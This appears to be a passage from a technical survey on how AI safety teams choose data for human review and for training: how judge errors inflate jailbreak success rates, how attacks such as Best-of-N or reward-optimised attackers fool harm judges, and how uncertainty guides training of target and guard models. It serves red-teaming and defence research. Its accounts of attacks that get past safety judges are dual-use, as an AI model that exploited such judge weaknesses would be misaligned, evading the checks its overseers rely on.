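*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) ran a judge eight times on each of 7,040 responses to unsafe requests. People had rated about 30% of the responses as unsafe. On average, 83% of the judge's votes on a safe response were "safe", compared with 5% on an unsafe one. Labelling only the responses with close votes, meaning three to five "safe" votes out of eight, would have missed at least about 87% of the unsafe responses. A close vote requires at least 37.5% "safe" votes, and with an average of 5%, at most 0.05/0.375, or about 13%, of the unsafe responses can have that many. The study's method aims to limit the share of unsafe responses that escape human review, so people have to read the judge's confident flags as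 well as its doubtful ones.

High scores have the opposite weakness, because they also collect the harmless responses that fool the judge most thoroughly. How many there are depends on how often the target really fails. With p, s and f as before (the true harmful rate, the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags):

share of flags that are real = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

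In the earlier example, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, 36% of the judge's flags marked real failures when the target failed 3% of the time. That share rises to 95% when the target fails half the time and drops to 2% when it fails once in a thousand attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to automatically checked mathematics. When a model needs many attempts before the checker accepts an answer, the accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

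Real judges can be worse than the one in this example. The panel of judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It flagged so many safe responses partly because its developers tuned it to avoid misses. In a pool with 3% harmful responses, only about 6% of the responses it flagged would be harmful. In *Escaping Alignment*, Granite's flags were right 14% of the time overall. On the 20 prompts that were hardest to jailbreak, only 2 of the 97 labelled responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful.

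Best-of-N is an extreme case of this problem, because a judge that wrongly flags one response in a thousand will almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000 attempts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate against the smallest target, Gemma-3-1B. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the precision of the judge's flags.

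This correction can be too severe because it treats every success as if it depended on a single flag. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* found that most runs with repeated sampling had several harmful responses, so false positives often affected them less than they affected single attempts. Best-of-N's fall to last place therefore shows what can go wrong when one flag is enough to count as a success, but it isn't evidence that repeated sampling produces mostly false failures.

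An attacker can also use the judge's score directly as its reward. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested one such attack, and JailJudge had an AUROC of 0.48 on the responses it produced. But across the attacks, neither the judges' scores nor human harmfulness ratings rose consistently as optimisation continued. The evidence that attacks get better at fooling the judge over time is therefore weaker than the evidence that many attempts will eventually fool it by chance.

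A judge that ranks a whole pool of responses well can still be poor at choosing among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied the quality of chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts, with four answers per prompt. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given. A harm judge could have the same problem if its overall performance comes mainly from distinguishing refusals from other responses.

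The harm from a false positive depends on whether an expert reviews it. If an expert reads the highest-scoring responses, each false positive wastes one label but reveals a confident mistake by the judge. If nobody reads them, the false positives count as successful attacks or enter the training data. Selecting responses with uncertain scores avoids the false positives that most convince the judge, but it also means that no expert corrects them.

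Responses that score near the judge's threshold are more useful for checking a conclusion than for finding failures. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compared four versions of an attack and had one person label 250 responses, oversampling those just above and below the threshold, where a small error changes the verdict. After the researchers reweighted the results to represent the full set, the human labels changed the estimated success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points, and the main ordering of the attacks stayed the same.

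### Noise, ambiguity and real failures

*ADVERSA* (2026) describes a case in which judge uncertainty seemed to find only noise. Three judges scored responses from 1 for a flat refusal upwards, with 4 or more counting as a jailbreak. They were unanimous about all four jailbreaks, and most of their disagreement was over whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2. An expert who read only the responses with split scores would have found none of the jailbreaks. But four is a very small number, and the judges themselves decided what counted as a jailbreak. Many of the splits would also disappear if disagreement were measured on the final verdict rather than the score, since a 1 and a 2 both mean that the attack failed.

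Disagreement caused by ambiguous policies is harder to resolve. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) used five judges and sent every 3–2 split to human reviewers, including 11.6% of the verdicts on harm. The researchers also examined 39 cases in which the judges' majority verdict on harm differed from that of human annotators, and attributed 24 to borderline severity, 10 to cultural context and 5 to plain errors by the judges. Labels for the 34 borderline or cultural cases would mostly record how one group of people reads the policy.

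When two judges disagree about a case, it often still has a clear answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to safety, two people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases on which two judges disagreed. That was 8.4 times the rate for the other cases, so judge disagreement was a sign of ambiguity. But in the remaining 73% of the splits, the people agreed, and at least one judge was wrong. The two judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, which a search for disagreement would have missed.

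More than a third of Wan and colleagues' splits in a raw pool were real failures, so the claim that judge uncertainty finds only noise is too strong there. The claim is much closer to true in a pool that a judge has already filtered. Neither Wan and colleagues nor *A Coin Flip for Safety* ranked the same prompts by how evenly the target split between refusing and complying, so it is unknown whether the target's refusal uncertainty would do better in either pool.

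## Selecting data to train the target

The argument for choosing examples by the target's uncertainty is strongest when a team is about to retrain the target. It has three premises: the training should change the target, the target learns most from prompts on which its rollouts have mixed outcomes, and the verdicts on those rollouts are correct. If all three hold, the team should rank its harmful prompts by p(1 − p), where p is the harmful rate, and ignore how unsure the judge is about single responses. Each premise has exceptions, and the judge's uncertainty matters again when the third fails.

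### The model that learns

Hassan and colleagues selected posts by the entropy of the safety classifier they were retraining. They spread the selection across clusters of similar posts and had GPT-3.5 write five variations of each labelled post. With 100 posts chosen this way and 500 variations, a second classifier that played no part in the selection reached an F1 score of 71.5%. It reached 66.0% with random posts and 68.2% with the highest-entropy posts from the whole pool, so more than half of the gain over random selection came from spreading the selection across clusters.

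All of that gain was in classifier accuracy. Nobody retrained a chatbot on the selected posts, and there is no reason to expect that the posts that are hard for a classifier to sort are the ones a chatbot answers badly.

A team can instead leave the target alone and retrain the guard model that screens its responses, in which case the guard's uncertainty is the relevant one. Training the target on selected prompts also usually changes how it responds to other prompts. For example, a target that learns to refuse a few hundred role-play jailbreaks may start refusing harmless role-play too, and p(1 − p) doesn't account for those added refusals.

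### Why uniform groups teach nothing

The second premise comes from reinforcement learning, and in particular from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that developers widely use to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one prompt, gives each a reward, and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely. If every rollout gets the same reward, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt adds nothing to the update. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, GRPO can't distinguish a group of eight safe responses from a group of eight harmful ones, because both produce eight zeros. They also give the chance that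 a group of G rollouts contains both kinds:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The quantity p(1 − p) appears before the division by the standard deviation. Let a safe response earn 1 and a harmful one 0, so the average reward is 1 − p. A safe response is then p above the average, and a harmful one is 1 − p below it. Averaging the squares of these gaps gives:

(1 − p) × p² + p × (1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

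This is the variance of the reward and, like refusal uncertainty, it peaks at one half. *LearnAlign* (2025) interprets p as how often the model finds a good response that it can learn from, and 1 − p as how much room it has to improve. The table compares this variance with the chance of a mixed group of eight. Its last column gives the average number of rollouts needed to see both outcomes at least once, which is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this number, about ten at a success rate of 10%, to argue against sampling until a group is mixed.

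| Harmful rate p | p(1 − p) | Chance that 8 rollouts are mixed | Rollouts needed to see both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | 3 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.21 | 94% | 3.8 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% | 10.1 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.01 | 8% | 100 |

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, connect the variance, p(1 − p), to how much a model can improve. For a small update, the expected improvement is roughly proportional to the squared size of the gradient. Under some assumptions about how the gradients of different tokens relate, they prove that this can't exceed the variance times a second factor that depends on the model. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives another bound proportional to the variance and uses it to justify keeping prompts of intermediate difficulty.

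The experiments behind this premise mostly use mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025) sampled 16 responses per problem and kept drawing new problems until the batch was full of ones with both right and wrong answers. This step raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. It was the last of five changes added one after another, so the gain might have been different without the other four.

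Foster and colleagues tested the ranking itself by sampling eight attempts at each problem, usually in a pool four times as large as the training batch, and training on the problems with the highest p(1 − p). In five comparisons, this method reached the ordinary method's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer training steps, and its final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 points higher. The extra sampling offsets part of this saving, although in their timings sampling took much less time than training when training used few rollouts.

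### When one half isn't the best rate

Foster and colleagues' theorem sets an upper limit on how much a prompt can teach the model in one step. A prompt with a tiny variance can't teach it much, but one with a large variance may not either. Foster and colleagues also found that training on high-variance problems didn't always improve performance.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation further weakens the case for preferring prompts at p = 0.5. It makes the average squared advantage 1 in every mixed group, whatever p is, so the expected size of the gradient no longer depends on p(1 − p). p still affects the chance of getting a mixed group, but with eight rollouts that chance hardly changes between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7. With 64 rollouts, even a prompt with p = 0.1 produces a mixed group 99.9% of the time. Under GRPO, a team therefore has a good reason to drop prompts whose rollouts all have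 the same outcome, but little reason to prefer a prompt at 0.5 over one at 0.3.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) makes a more direct challenge. It estimates each problem's difficulty from repeated attempts by the untrained model, selects 10% of the problems by different difficulty rules, and trains with GRPO on each selection. It favours the hard problems. One possible explanation is that difficulty changes during training. A problem that the model solves half the time at the start may soon be too easy to teach it anything, while one that it solves 10% of the time will reach the middle of the range later. A ranking by p(1 − p) measured only once, before training, doesn't account for this change.

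The peak at one half also depends on using reinforcement learning. Many red teams instead use supervised fine-tuning, in which the target learns to imitate a supplied safe response. In a toy model, suppose a target has only two possible responses to a prompt, one safe and one harmful, and training can adjust only the log-odds of the safe one. The chance of a safe response is 1 − p. Reinforcement learning raises that chance directly, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p). Supervised fine-tuning raises the logarithm of the chance, and its slope is p. At p = 0.9, the slope is 0.09 for reinforcement learning and 0.9 for supervised fine-tuning. When a safe response is available to imitate, this argument favours the prompts on which the target fails most often over those on which it is most uncertain.

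Preference training falls between the two. In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses to each attack and trained the target to prefer a safe response over an unsafe one to the same prompt. A prompt whose responses are all safe or all unsafe can't supply such a pair, but once a pair exists, nothing in the method favours a prompt at 0.5 over one at 0.2. Attack success on their own test set fell from 62.2% to 7.0% in three rounds, but they didn't compare mixed prompts with any other selection, so the fall doesn't show how much choosing mixed prompts helped.

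Safety training often starts with a rate of safe responses far from one half. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests on harmful prompts, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe and so gave GRPO no signal. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's average error across three harmful-request benchmarks and one over-refusal test from 22.6% to 24.9%. Their full method, which adds a safe reference response for the target to imitate, reduced the error to 1.7%. The method also changes the rewards and protects behaviour on harmless prompts, so the references alone may not explain the improvement. Still, the target could evidently learn from prompts that gave GRPO no signal.

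Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *CHASE*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 800 plain harmful requests, which it already refused, and about 800 rewritten versions, with which it complied. Rollouts in most groups were nearly uniform, so they gave GRPO almost no signal. Training still raised the refusal rate on the rewritten requests from 0% to 48%, probably because a few rollouts differed. The researchers then sampled the half-trained target at a high temperature, kept its best refusals, and had another model write refusals for requests the target never refused. They fine-tuned the target on all of these refusals alongside harmless examples. The finished target refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but its score on a general conversation benchmark dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

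### Verdicts on mixed prompts

The third premise is the weakest, because a judge's mistake can turn a uniform group into a mixed one. Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts. The target always handles 900 of them safely and fails half the time on the other 100. The judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and the team samples eight rollouts per prompt. About 99 of the 100 unstable prompts will produce a mixed group, but so will about 70 of the 900 safe ones. If the team discards the uniform groups, about 41% of the prompts left in the training set will be there only because the judge made an error.

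GRPO then gives those errors extra weight. If the judge mistakenly flags one of eight safe responses, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each, so the target learns to avoid a safe response. The opposite mistake does more damage. If all eight responses are harmful and the judge passes one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, and the target learns to give it more often.

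Using the judge's score as the reward, instead of its verdict, can make training on borderline responses worse. Eight responses with scores between 0.48 and 0.52 are nearly tied, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales their differences up to match those in a group of clear refusals and clear failures. A team that selected prompts by the judge's uncertainty and then trained the target with GRPO would get many such groups. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

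Researchers disagree about how much error the training can tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct answers to some questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. Performance stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of the answers wrong. Beyond that, Qwen tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama degraded at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite view and stresses that real errors are often systematic and ambiguous rather than random. Even *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that model-based judges' errors are neither uniform nor independent.

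*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports as a rough guide that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained model worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. A harm judge can easily exceed 92% on a raw pool by recognising refusals. But its accuracy may be much lower on the prompts that pass a filter for mixed outcomes, which are the ones the target trains on.

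### The hardest half against a random half

Gupta and colleagues ran the most detailed test of selecting safety data by the target's own rollouts, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They gave both models the same 5,000 jailbreak prompts, with 64 rollouts each, and counted a prompt as eligible if it produced both harmful and safe rollouts. This left 2,388 eligible prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. Most of the rest never produced a rollout judged harmful, while 5 prompts for the 8B model and 8 for the 3B model produced only harmful ones.

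For each eligible prompt, the researchers picked one of the target's own safe responses at random as the response to imitate. They fine-tuned one copy of the target on the half of the eligible prompts with the highest harmful rates and another copy on a random half. A prompt in both sets had the same safe response, so only the choice of prompts differed.

They also trained two versions on these prompts alternated with an equal number of lookalikes, which are written like jailbreaks but ask for something harmless. For the lookalikes, they trained the target to imitate an actual answer. To get these answers, they sampled four rollouts per lookalike and kept the prompt if the target answered at least once.

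The table shows results on held-out prompts from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training prompts, and on plain harmless prompts from a second dataset, WildGuardMix. Lower is better in every column.

| Training data | 8B: attacks succeeding | 8B: lookalikes refused | 8B: plain prompts refused | 3B: attacks succeeding | 3B: lookalikes refused | 3B: plain prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
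| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half with lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half with lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Without the lookalikes, the choice of prompts barely mattered. Training on either the hardest half or the random half nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the resulting targets were hardly an improvement because they refused most things resembling a jailbreak and a third to a half of plain harmless requests. With the lookalikes included, training on the hardest half instead of the random half lowered the attack success rate by 2.8 points on the 8B model and 3.4 points on the 3B model. It also raised the refusal rate on the lookalikes by 19.0 and 13.8 points,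 respectively.

Training on the hardest half may simply have made the target more cautious, which a team could also achieve by using fewer lookalikes. The table allows a rough check, using a straight line between the results for the two random-half versions of the 8B model, with and without lookalikes. At the point on that line where 5.1% of attacks succeed, the target would refuse about 58% of lookalikes. The target trained on the hardest half with lookalikes refused 49.0%. On the 3B model, the figures are 75% and 66.2%. So selection seems to have reduced over-refusal by about nine points on both models, compared with just adjusting the mix. But the true path between the two versions may curve below the straight line, in which case some or all of this benefit would disappear. Nobody trained targets on the intermediate mixes, which would settle the question.

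Other results are less favourable. WildGuardMix attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time against the original 8B model, 2.9% after training on the hardest half with lookalikes, and 4.4% after training on the random half with lookalikes. These results contradict Gupta and colleagues' description of the mixed versions as well below the original on all three attack benchmarks. Fine-tuning on plain harmless prompts alone also cut successful WildJailbreak attacks on the 3B model from 20.1% to 11.8%, so part of that model's improvement didn't come from jailbreak examples. The researchers used one random seed and chose the 50% cut-off after seeing the distribution of harmful rates.

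They suggest that the target learns finer distinctions from the easier prompts in the random half, and that these distinctions carry over to harmless lookalikes. If that is right, a team that selects only the hardest attacks gets a lower attack rate but more over-refusal, and needs to measure both.

### Failure rate or uncertainty?

Gupta and colleagues ranked prompts by harmful rate, p, rather than by p(1 − p). The two rules put prompts in the same order when p is below 0.5 and in the opposite order when p is above 0.5. Most prompts in their pool had p below 0.5, so the two rules would have selected almost the same half.

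For the 8B model, the hardest half contained 1,194 prompts with harmful rates of at least 9.4%. Ranking by the target's uncertainty, p(1 − p), would drop only the prompts above roughly 90% and replace them with prompts just below 9.4%. Only 115 prompts had harmful rates of 80% or more, so at least 90% of the selection would stay the same. For the 3B model, at most 116 of 1,244 prompts would be replaced. The experiment therefore tests selection by uncertainty nearly as well as selection by failure rate, and it can't show which works better.

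With a smaller budget, the two rules choose mostly different prompts. If a team could train on only a tenth of the 8B pool, or 239 prompts, ranking by failure rate would select exactly the prompts with rates of 60% or above. Ranking by p(1 − p) would first take the 197 prompts between 40% and 60%, then 42 from just outside that range. The two selections would share at most 42 prompts, or 18%.

The toy model of supervised fine-tuning favours choosing prompts by failure rate, but labels are less reliable on prompts that fail often. The target is trained to imitate responses that the judges passed as safe, and when most rollouts are harmful, a larger share of the passed ones are mistakes. Suppose the panel misses 10% of harmful responses and never flags a safe one. At a failure rate of p = 0.1, about 1% of the responses it passes are harmful. At p = 0.5, the figure is 9%, and at p = 0.9 it is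 47%. A team that trains on the most frequently failing prompts should have a person check the passed responses before training the target on them.

About 466 prompts sit at the other end of the ranking, each with a single harmful verdict from the 8B model's 64 rollouts. Judge error could account for any share of them. Independent errors at a rate of 0.05% would explain about 83, a rate of 0.1% would explain about 167, and a rate of about 0.3% would explain them all. Gupta and colleagues didn't measure the panel's error rate on these rollouts, but a human check of the flagged responses would have shown how many were judge errors.

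These doubtful prompts were all in the easier half, so the hardest half contained none and the random half contained about 233, a fifth of its total. Part of the hardest half's advantage may come from leaving out prompts that the target could not learn from. A mistaken flag does little harm in this design, because the target is only trained on a safe response that it already gives nearly every time. Under GRPO with the same 64 rollouts, a single flagged response would get an advantage of about −7.9, so the same error could make the target less likely to give a good response.

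Gupta and colleagues didn't train a third copy on prompts on which their three guards disagreed, and none of the other studies here retrained one target on both kinds of selection from the same pool. The conclusion that the target's uncertainty is a better guide than the judge's for training the target is therefore an inference from how the training works, supported by a comparison with random selection.

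### Prompts defended exactly once

An earlier system, *DART* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024), had already used the target's repeated attempts to choose its training data. It trained an attacker and a target together, both starting from Llama-2-7B. In each round, the target responded several times to every attack. A response counted as a successful defence if one reward model scored it as safe enough and another scored it as helpful enough. If the target defended against a prompt exactly once, that prompt and the successful response went into the next round's training data. Jiang and colleagues took the idea from active learning, reasoning that prompts are valuable if they are hard to defend against.

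This rule favours prompts that the target nearly always fails over those it fails about half the time. With five attempts, for example, exactly one successful defence is most likely when the target has a 20% chance of defending, or a harmful rate of 0.8 if helpfulness plays no part.

People rated 34.3% of the original target's responses to a set of adversarial prompts as violations, compared with 16% after DART. The rate was 20% after a reimplementation of MART, an earlier system that accepted any response above the score thresholds. DART also required new attacks to differ from those already collected, so the 4-point difference can't be attributed to the selection rule alone. Jiang and colleagues added each change to MART separately and report that each made the target safer, but they give human ratings only for the combination.

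Keeping prompts with a single successful defence can also let the judge's mistakes into the training data. Suppose the target responds harmfully to a prompt every time and the judge misses 10% of harmful responses. In five attempts, there is a 33% chance that the judge labels exactly one response safe. The prompt is then kept, with a harmful response marked as the one to imitate.

DART's results show how much the judge matters. Jiang and colleagues found many bad labels in the public data for their safety model, so they relabelled part of the data and repeated the experiment with three versions of the model.

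| Accuracy of the safety model | Violations after MART | Violations after DART |
|---|---|---|
| 55.8% | 35% | 32.7% |
| 64.1% | 24.3% | 20.7% |
| 65.3% | 20% | 16% |

DART did better than MART every time, by 2.3 to 4 points, while replacing the worst safety model with the best lowered DART's violations by 16.7 points. A team in this position would have gained far more from cleaner labels for its judge than from a better rule for choosing the target's prompts. DART also improved its target with a safety model well below the 81% accuracy threshold in *Checking the Checkers*, so that threshold isn't universal. DART may be less sensitive to the safety model's errors because, unlike a group-based method, it imitates selected responses and never trains against the rejected ones.

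### Following a target as it changes

Every round of training changes p, so a prompt that split the target's rollouts earlier may now get only refusals. Jiang and colleagues tested using the original target to select data throughout training, and concluded that the selection needs to use the latest version.

Yun and colleagues apply the same principle to the attacker by training it against a target that is regularly retrained. After five rounds, they fine-tuned four small targets on attacks from all the rounds. On average, the targets resisted 99.7% of attacks from a range of methods, compared with 91.0% when the same kind of attacker trained against a fixed target. Retraining the target added only about 6% to the training time.

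Attacks from the changing set-up succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on the fixed set-up's attacks. When the set-ups were swapped, the success rate was 0.07%. The claimed improvement of more than 400 times is the ratio of these two rates, and it is so large mainly because the second is close to zero.

Despite its name, *Active Attacks* selects prompts by the toxicity classifier's harm score, not by uncertainty. The target is instructed to write the refusals, so the method can use prompts that always succeed, which GRPO can't. But the same classifier supplied the attacker's reward and measured the final defence rates, so neither would reflect attacks that the classifier misses.

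Training only on refusals could also cause over-refusal. Yun and colleagues checked for side effects on six general benchmarks, including science questions and school mathematics, and scores stayed about the same. But such benchmarks contain few requests that resemble attacks, and Gupta and colleagues' models over-refused mostly on those requests. A target could reach a defence rate near 100% either by learning to recognise attacks or by refusing anything that even slightly resembles them.

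### Harmless prompts near the boundary

For harmless prompts near the target's refusal boundary, the training should push towards answering.

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the target's activations to look for harmless prompts of this kind. Its method, RASS, has a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that sound similar. RASS then finds the direction in the target's activations that leads from harmful prompts to harmless prompts that models commonly refuse. It scores each rewrite by how closely its shift in activations from the original request follows that direction, and selects the highest-scoring ones.

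The score measures the boundary only indirectly, since it isn't based on how often the target refuses. It worked well for Llama-2-7B, which refused 61% of the selected English prompts, compared with 6% of the pool they came from. But an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 refused only 2.1% of its selected prompts, up from 1.6% of the pool, so most of them were probably far from the point where it would refuse half the time.

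To test RASS as a way to select training data, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on preference pairs from either RASS prompts or random prompts from the same pool. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, the Llama 2 model originally refused 76.5%. Training on random prompts lowered this to 75.1%, and training on RASS prompts lowered it to 73.8%. For Qwen2.5, the rates were 52.3%, 50.8% and 49.5%. Choosing prompts by the target's activations roughly doubled the effect of the training, but both models still refused about half or more of the harmless requests. Pan and colleagues report no attack success rates for this comparison, so the training that produced this small improvement may also have made the models less safe.

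## Selecting data to train the judge

When the judge is the model in training, its own uncertainty is the natural guide to which responses an expert should label. The usual training loss for a classifier shows why. If a response has score q and true label h, a training step moves the judge's log-odds in proportion to h − q. For a calibrated judge, h is 1 with probability q, so the average size of the step is proportional to:

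q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

This is 0.5 at q = 0.5 and 0.095 at q = 0.95, so a label on the uncertain response moves the judge about five times as far on average.

Uncertainty sampling loses its advantage when the judge is confidently wrong. If the judge scores a harmful response at 0.05, an expert's label moves the score by 0.95, nearly twice as far as it would from 0.5. But uncertainty sampling seldom sends experts such responses. A large move helps only if the label is right, so the labels have to come from someone other than the judge.

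### Labels from the judge itself

If the judge scores 100 responses at 0.6 and 40 of them are harmful, expert labels average 0.4. The average step is therefore −0.2, and the scores fall towards the true rate. The labels also show which 40 are harmful, so the judge can start to learn what sets them apart.

If the judge supplies the labels, it labels all 100 responses "harmful", because 0.6 is above the threshold. Every step is then +0.4, so training also raises the scores of the 60 harmless responses. Responses that start below 0.5 move towards 0 in the same way. The judge becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. The scores also move away from 0.5, so the next round of uncertainty sampling no longer selects these responses. A team that tracks the judge's average entropy could mistake the drop in entropy for progress.

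This argument rests on the loss function, and direct experimental evidence is scarce. The closest comes from OpenAI's moderation classifier, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023). Markov, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write harmful and harmless texts, and labelled each text by what the prompt asked for, without checking the result. Adding twice as many of these texts as they had properly labelled examples made the classifier worse. Smaller sets of machine-written texts did help with rare categories when people labelled and inspected them. The unchecked labels were probably more accurate than a judge's verdicts near 0.5.

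The vote among other models in *TriPlay-RL* breaks the loop, but any error that most of the voters share goes straight into the judge.

### OpenAI's three streams

Markov and colleagues needed examples of rare content. Only 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled contained hateful threats. They scored a large random sample of real traffic with the latest classifier, then chose some texts for labelling at random, some because they scored above a threshold for a given category, and some because their scores were closest to 0.5. To even out the selection, they then weighted each group of texts with similar metadata by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another counted only ten times as much.

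To test the method, the researchers began with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 texts and picked about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the selected texts broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of a random selection. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the selected texts and 0.03% of the random ones, or about 13 examples in a batch of 2,000 instead of fewer than one. The classifier trained on the selected texts improved more in all eight categories than the one trained on random texts.

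The comparison is between the whole mixture and random sampling, so it doesn't show how much the texts near 0.5 contributed. The high-scoring texts may have supplied most of the harmful examples. They also let labellers catch confident false alarms, which sampling near 0.5 misses. Only the random texts could include harmful content that the classifier confidently scored as safe, and at these base rates they would include very little of it.

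Some confident errors needed a different remedy. An early version of the classifier was confident that a neutral phrase naming Black women was hateful. The team wrote template sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people, which counted as hateful, and to random objects, which didn't. Adding 69,000 curated examples to a classifier's public training data raised its area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 (1 is perfect).

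### A few hundred expert labels

In August 2025, Google Research reported a much larger reduction in training data for a classifier that finds advertisements that break the rules. The blog post *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises the study. Google replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds and concentrated near the model's decision boundary. A model with 3.25 billion parameters trained on the expert labels matched the experts' judgements 55% to 65% better than one trained on the crowdsourced labels.

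The 10,000-fold reduction in the title is an upper figure for production systems. In the experiment, the number of labels fell by a factor of about 220 to 400.

KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that a smaller model trained on the expert labels did only about as well as it had on the full dataset. It also reports that the gains depended on high-quality labels, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8. The formula for kappa is:

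kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts each flag half of the examples, they agree on 50% by chance, so a kappa of 0.8 means that they agree on 90%. If each flags only 5%, chance agreement is already 90.5%, and the same kappa requires agreement on 98.1%. A team therefore can't judge its labels by raw agreement alone. It should also measure kappa on the examples it selects, because experts are likely to agree less about borderline examples than about a random sample.

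joejoe1313 credits the improvement to labelling cases near the boundary, but the experiment changed two things at once. The new labels covered different examples, and experts supplied them instead of a crowd. A model trained on 450 expert labels for random advertisements would show what the selection added, and one trained on crowd labels for the boundary cases would show what the experts added. Without those comparisons, the study is good evidence for a few hundred carefully chosen expert labels as a package, and much weaker evidence for uncertainty sampling.

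### When the experts disagree

If experts split 60 to 40 on cases like the thriller scene with vague weapons advice, a well-calibrated judge will end up scoring them near 0.6, however many labels the team buys. A score of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum, so uncertainty sampling will keep selecting these cases. If they take up 200 of every 500 labels, two-fifths of the budget goes to disagreements that more labels can't resolve.

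A clearer policy can reduce disagreement between labellers. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to review ambiguous cases and those on which outside labellers disagreed with the company's own auditors. They then added examples and sharper definitions to the labelling instructions. Dividing broad categories into finer ones also reduced disagreement. For hateful content, for example, the policy separates threats from derogatory stereotypes and exempts quotations used for commentary. After such a change, a team also needs to relabel old examples that the new wording affects, or the judge will train on labels from two different policies.

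Random audits are a poor way to find this kind of disagreement. When 97% of texts are harmless, a labeller who calls everything harmless will agree with the auditor 97% of the time. For each category, Markov and colleagues instead audited ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 0.5. They found labellers' false alarms in the first group and their misses in the second.

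### GuardReasoner's hard examples

The judge's uncertainty can also guide how a team uses labels it already has. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guard models of three sizes on about 127,000 labelled examples. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct label and had it write out the reasoning, then trained the guards to produce both the reasoning and the verdict.

Next, Liu and colleagues ran each trained guard several times on every training example, at a temperature of 1, and kept the examples that received both right and wrong verdicts. When the guard answers a single yes-or-no question, mixed verdicts always include a right one and a wrong one, whatever the true label is. A team could therefore find such examples in an unlabelled pool and buy labels only for them, although Liu and colleagues used data that was already labelled.

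For each hard example, they picked one right output and one wrong output at random and trained the guard to prefer the right one, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They also gave more weight to examples that the guard got wrong more often:

weight = 1 + scaled(number wrong − number right)

The scaling keeps the second term between −0.2 and 0.2, so the hardest example counts at most 1.5 times as much as the easiest. Unlike pure uncertainty sampling, this method gives more weight to an example with seven wrong verdicts out of eight than to one with a single wrong verdict, even though both have the same entropy.

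If a guard gets an example wrong every time, there is no correct output to use as the preferred one, so the examples it most consistently gets wrong are left out of the training set. Liu and colleagues trained three more guards on different parts of the data and added the hard examples those guards found. An example that the main guard always got wrong could then be included if another guard sometimes got it right. The final sets contained between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs.

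The table gives the average F1 score over three tasks: spotting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
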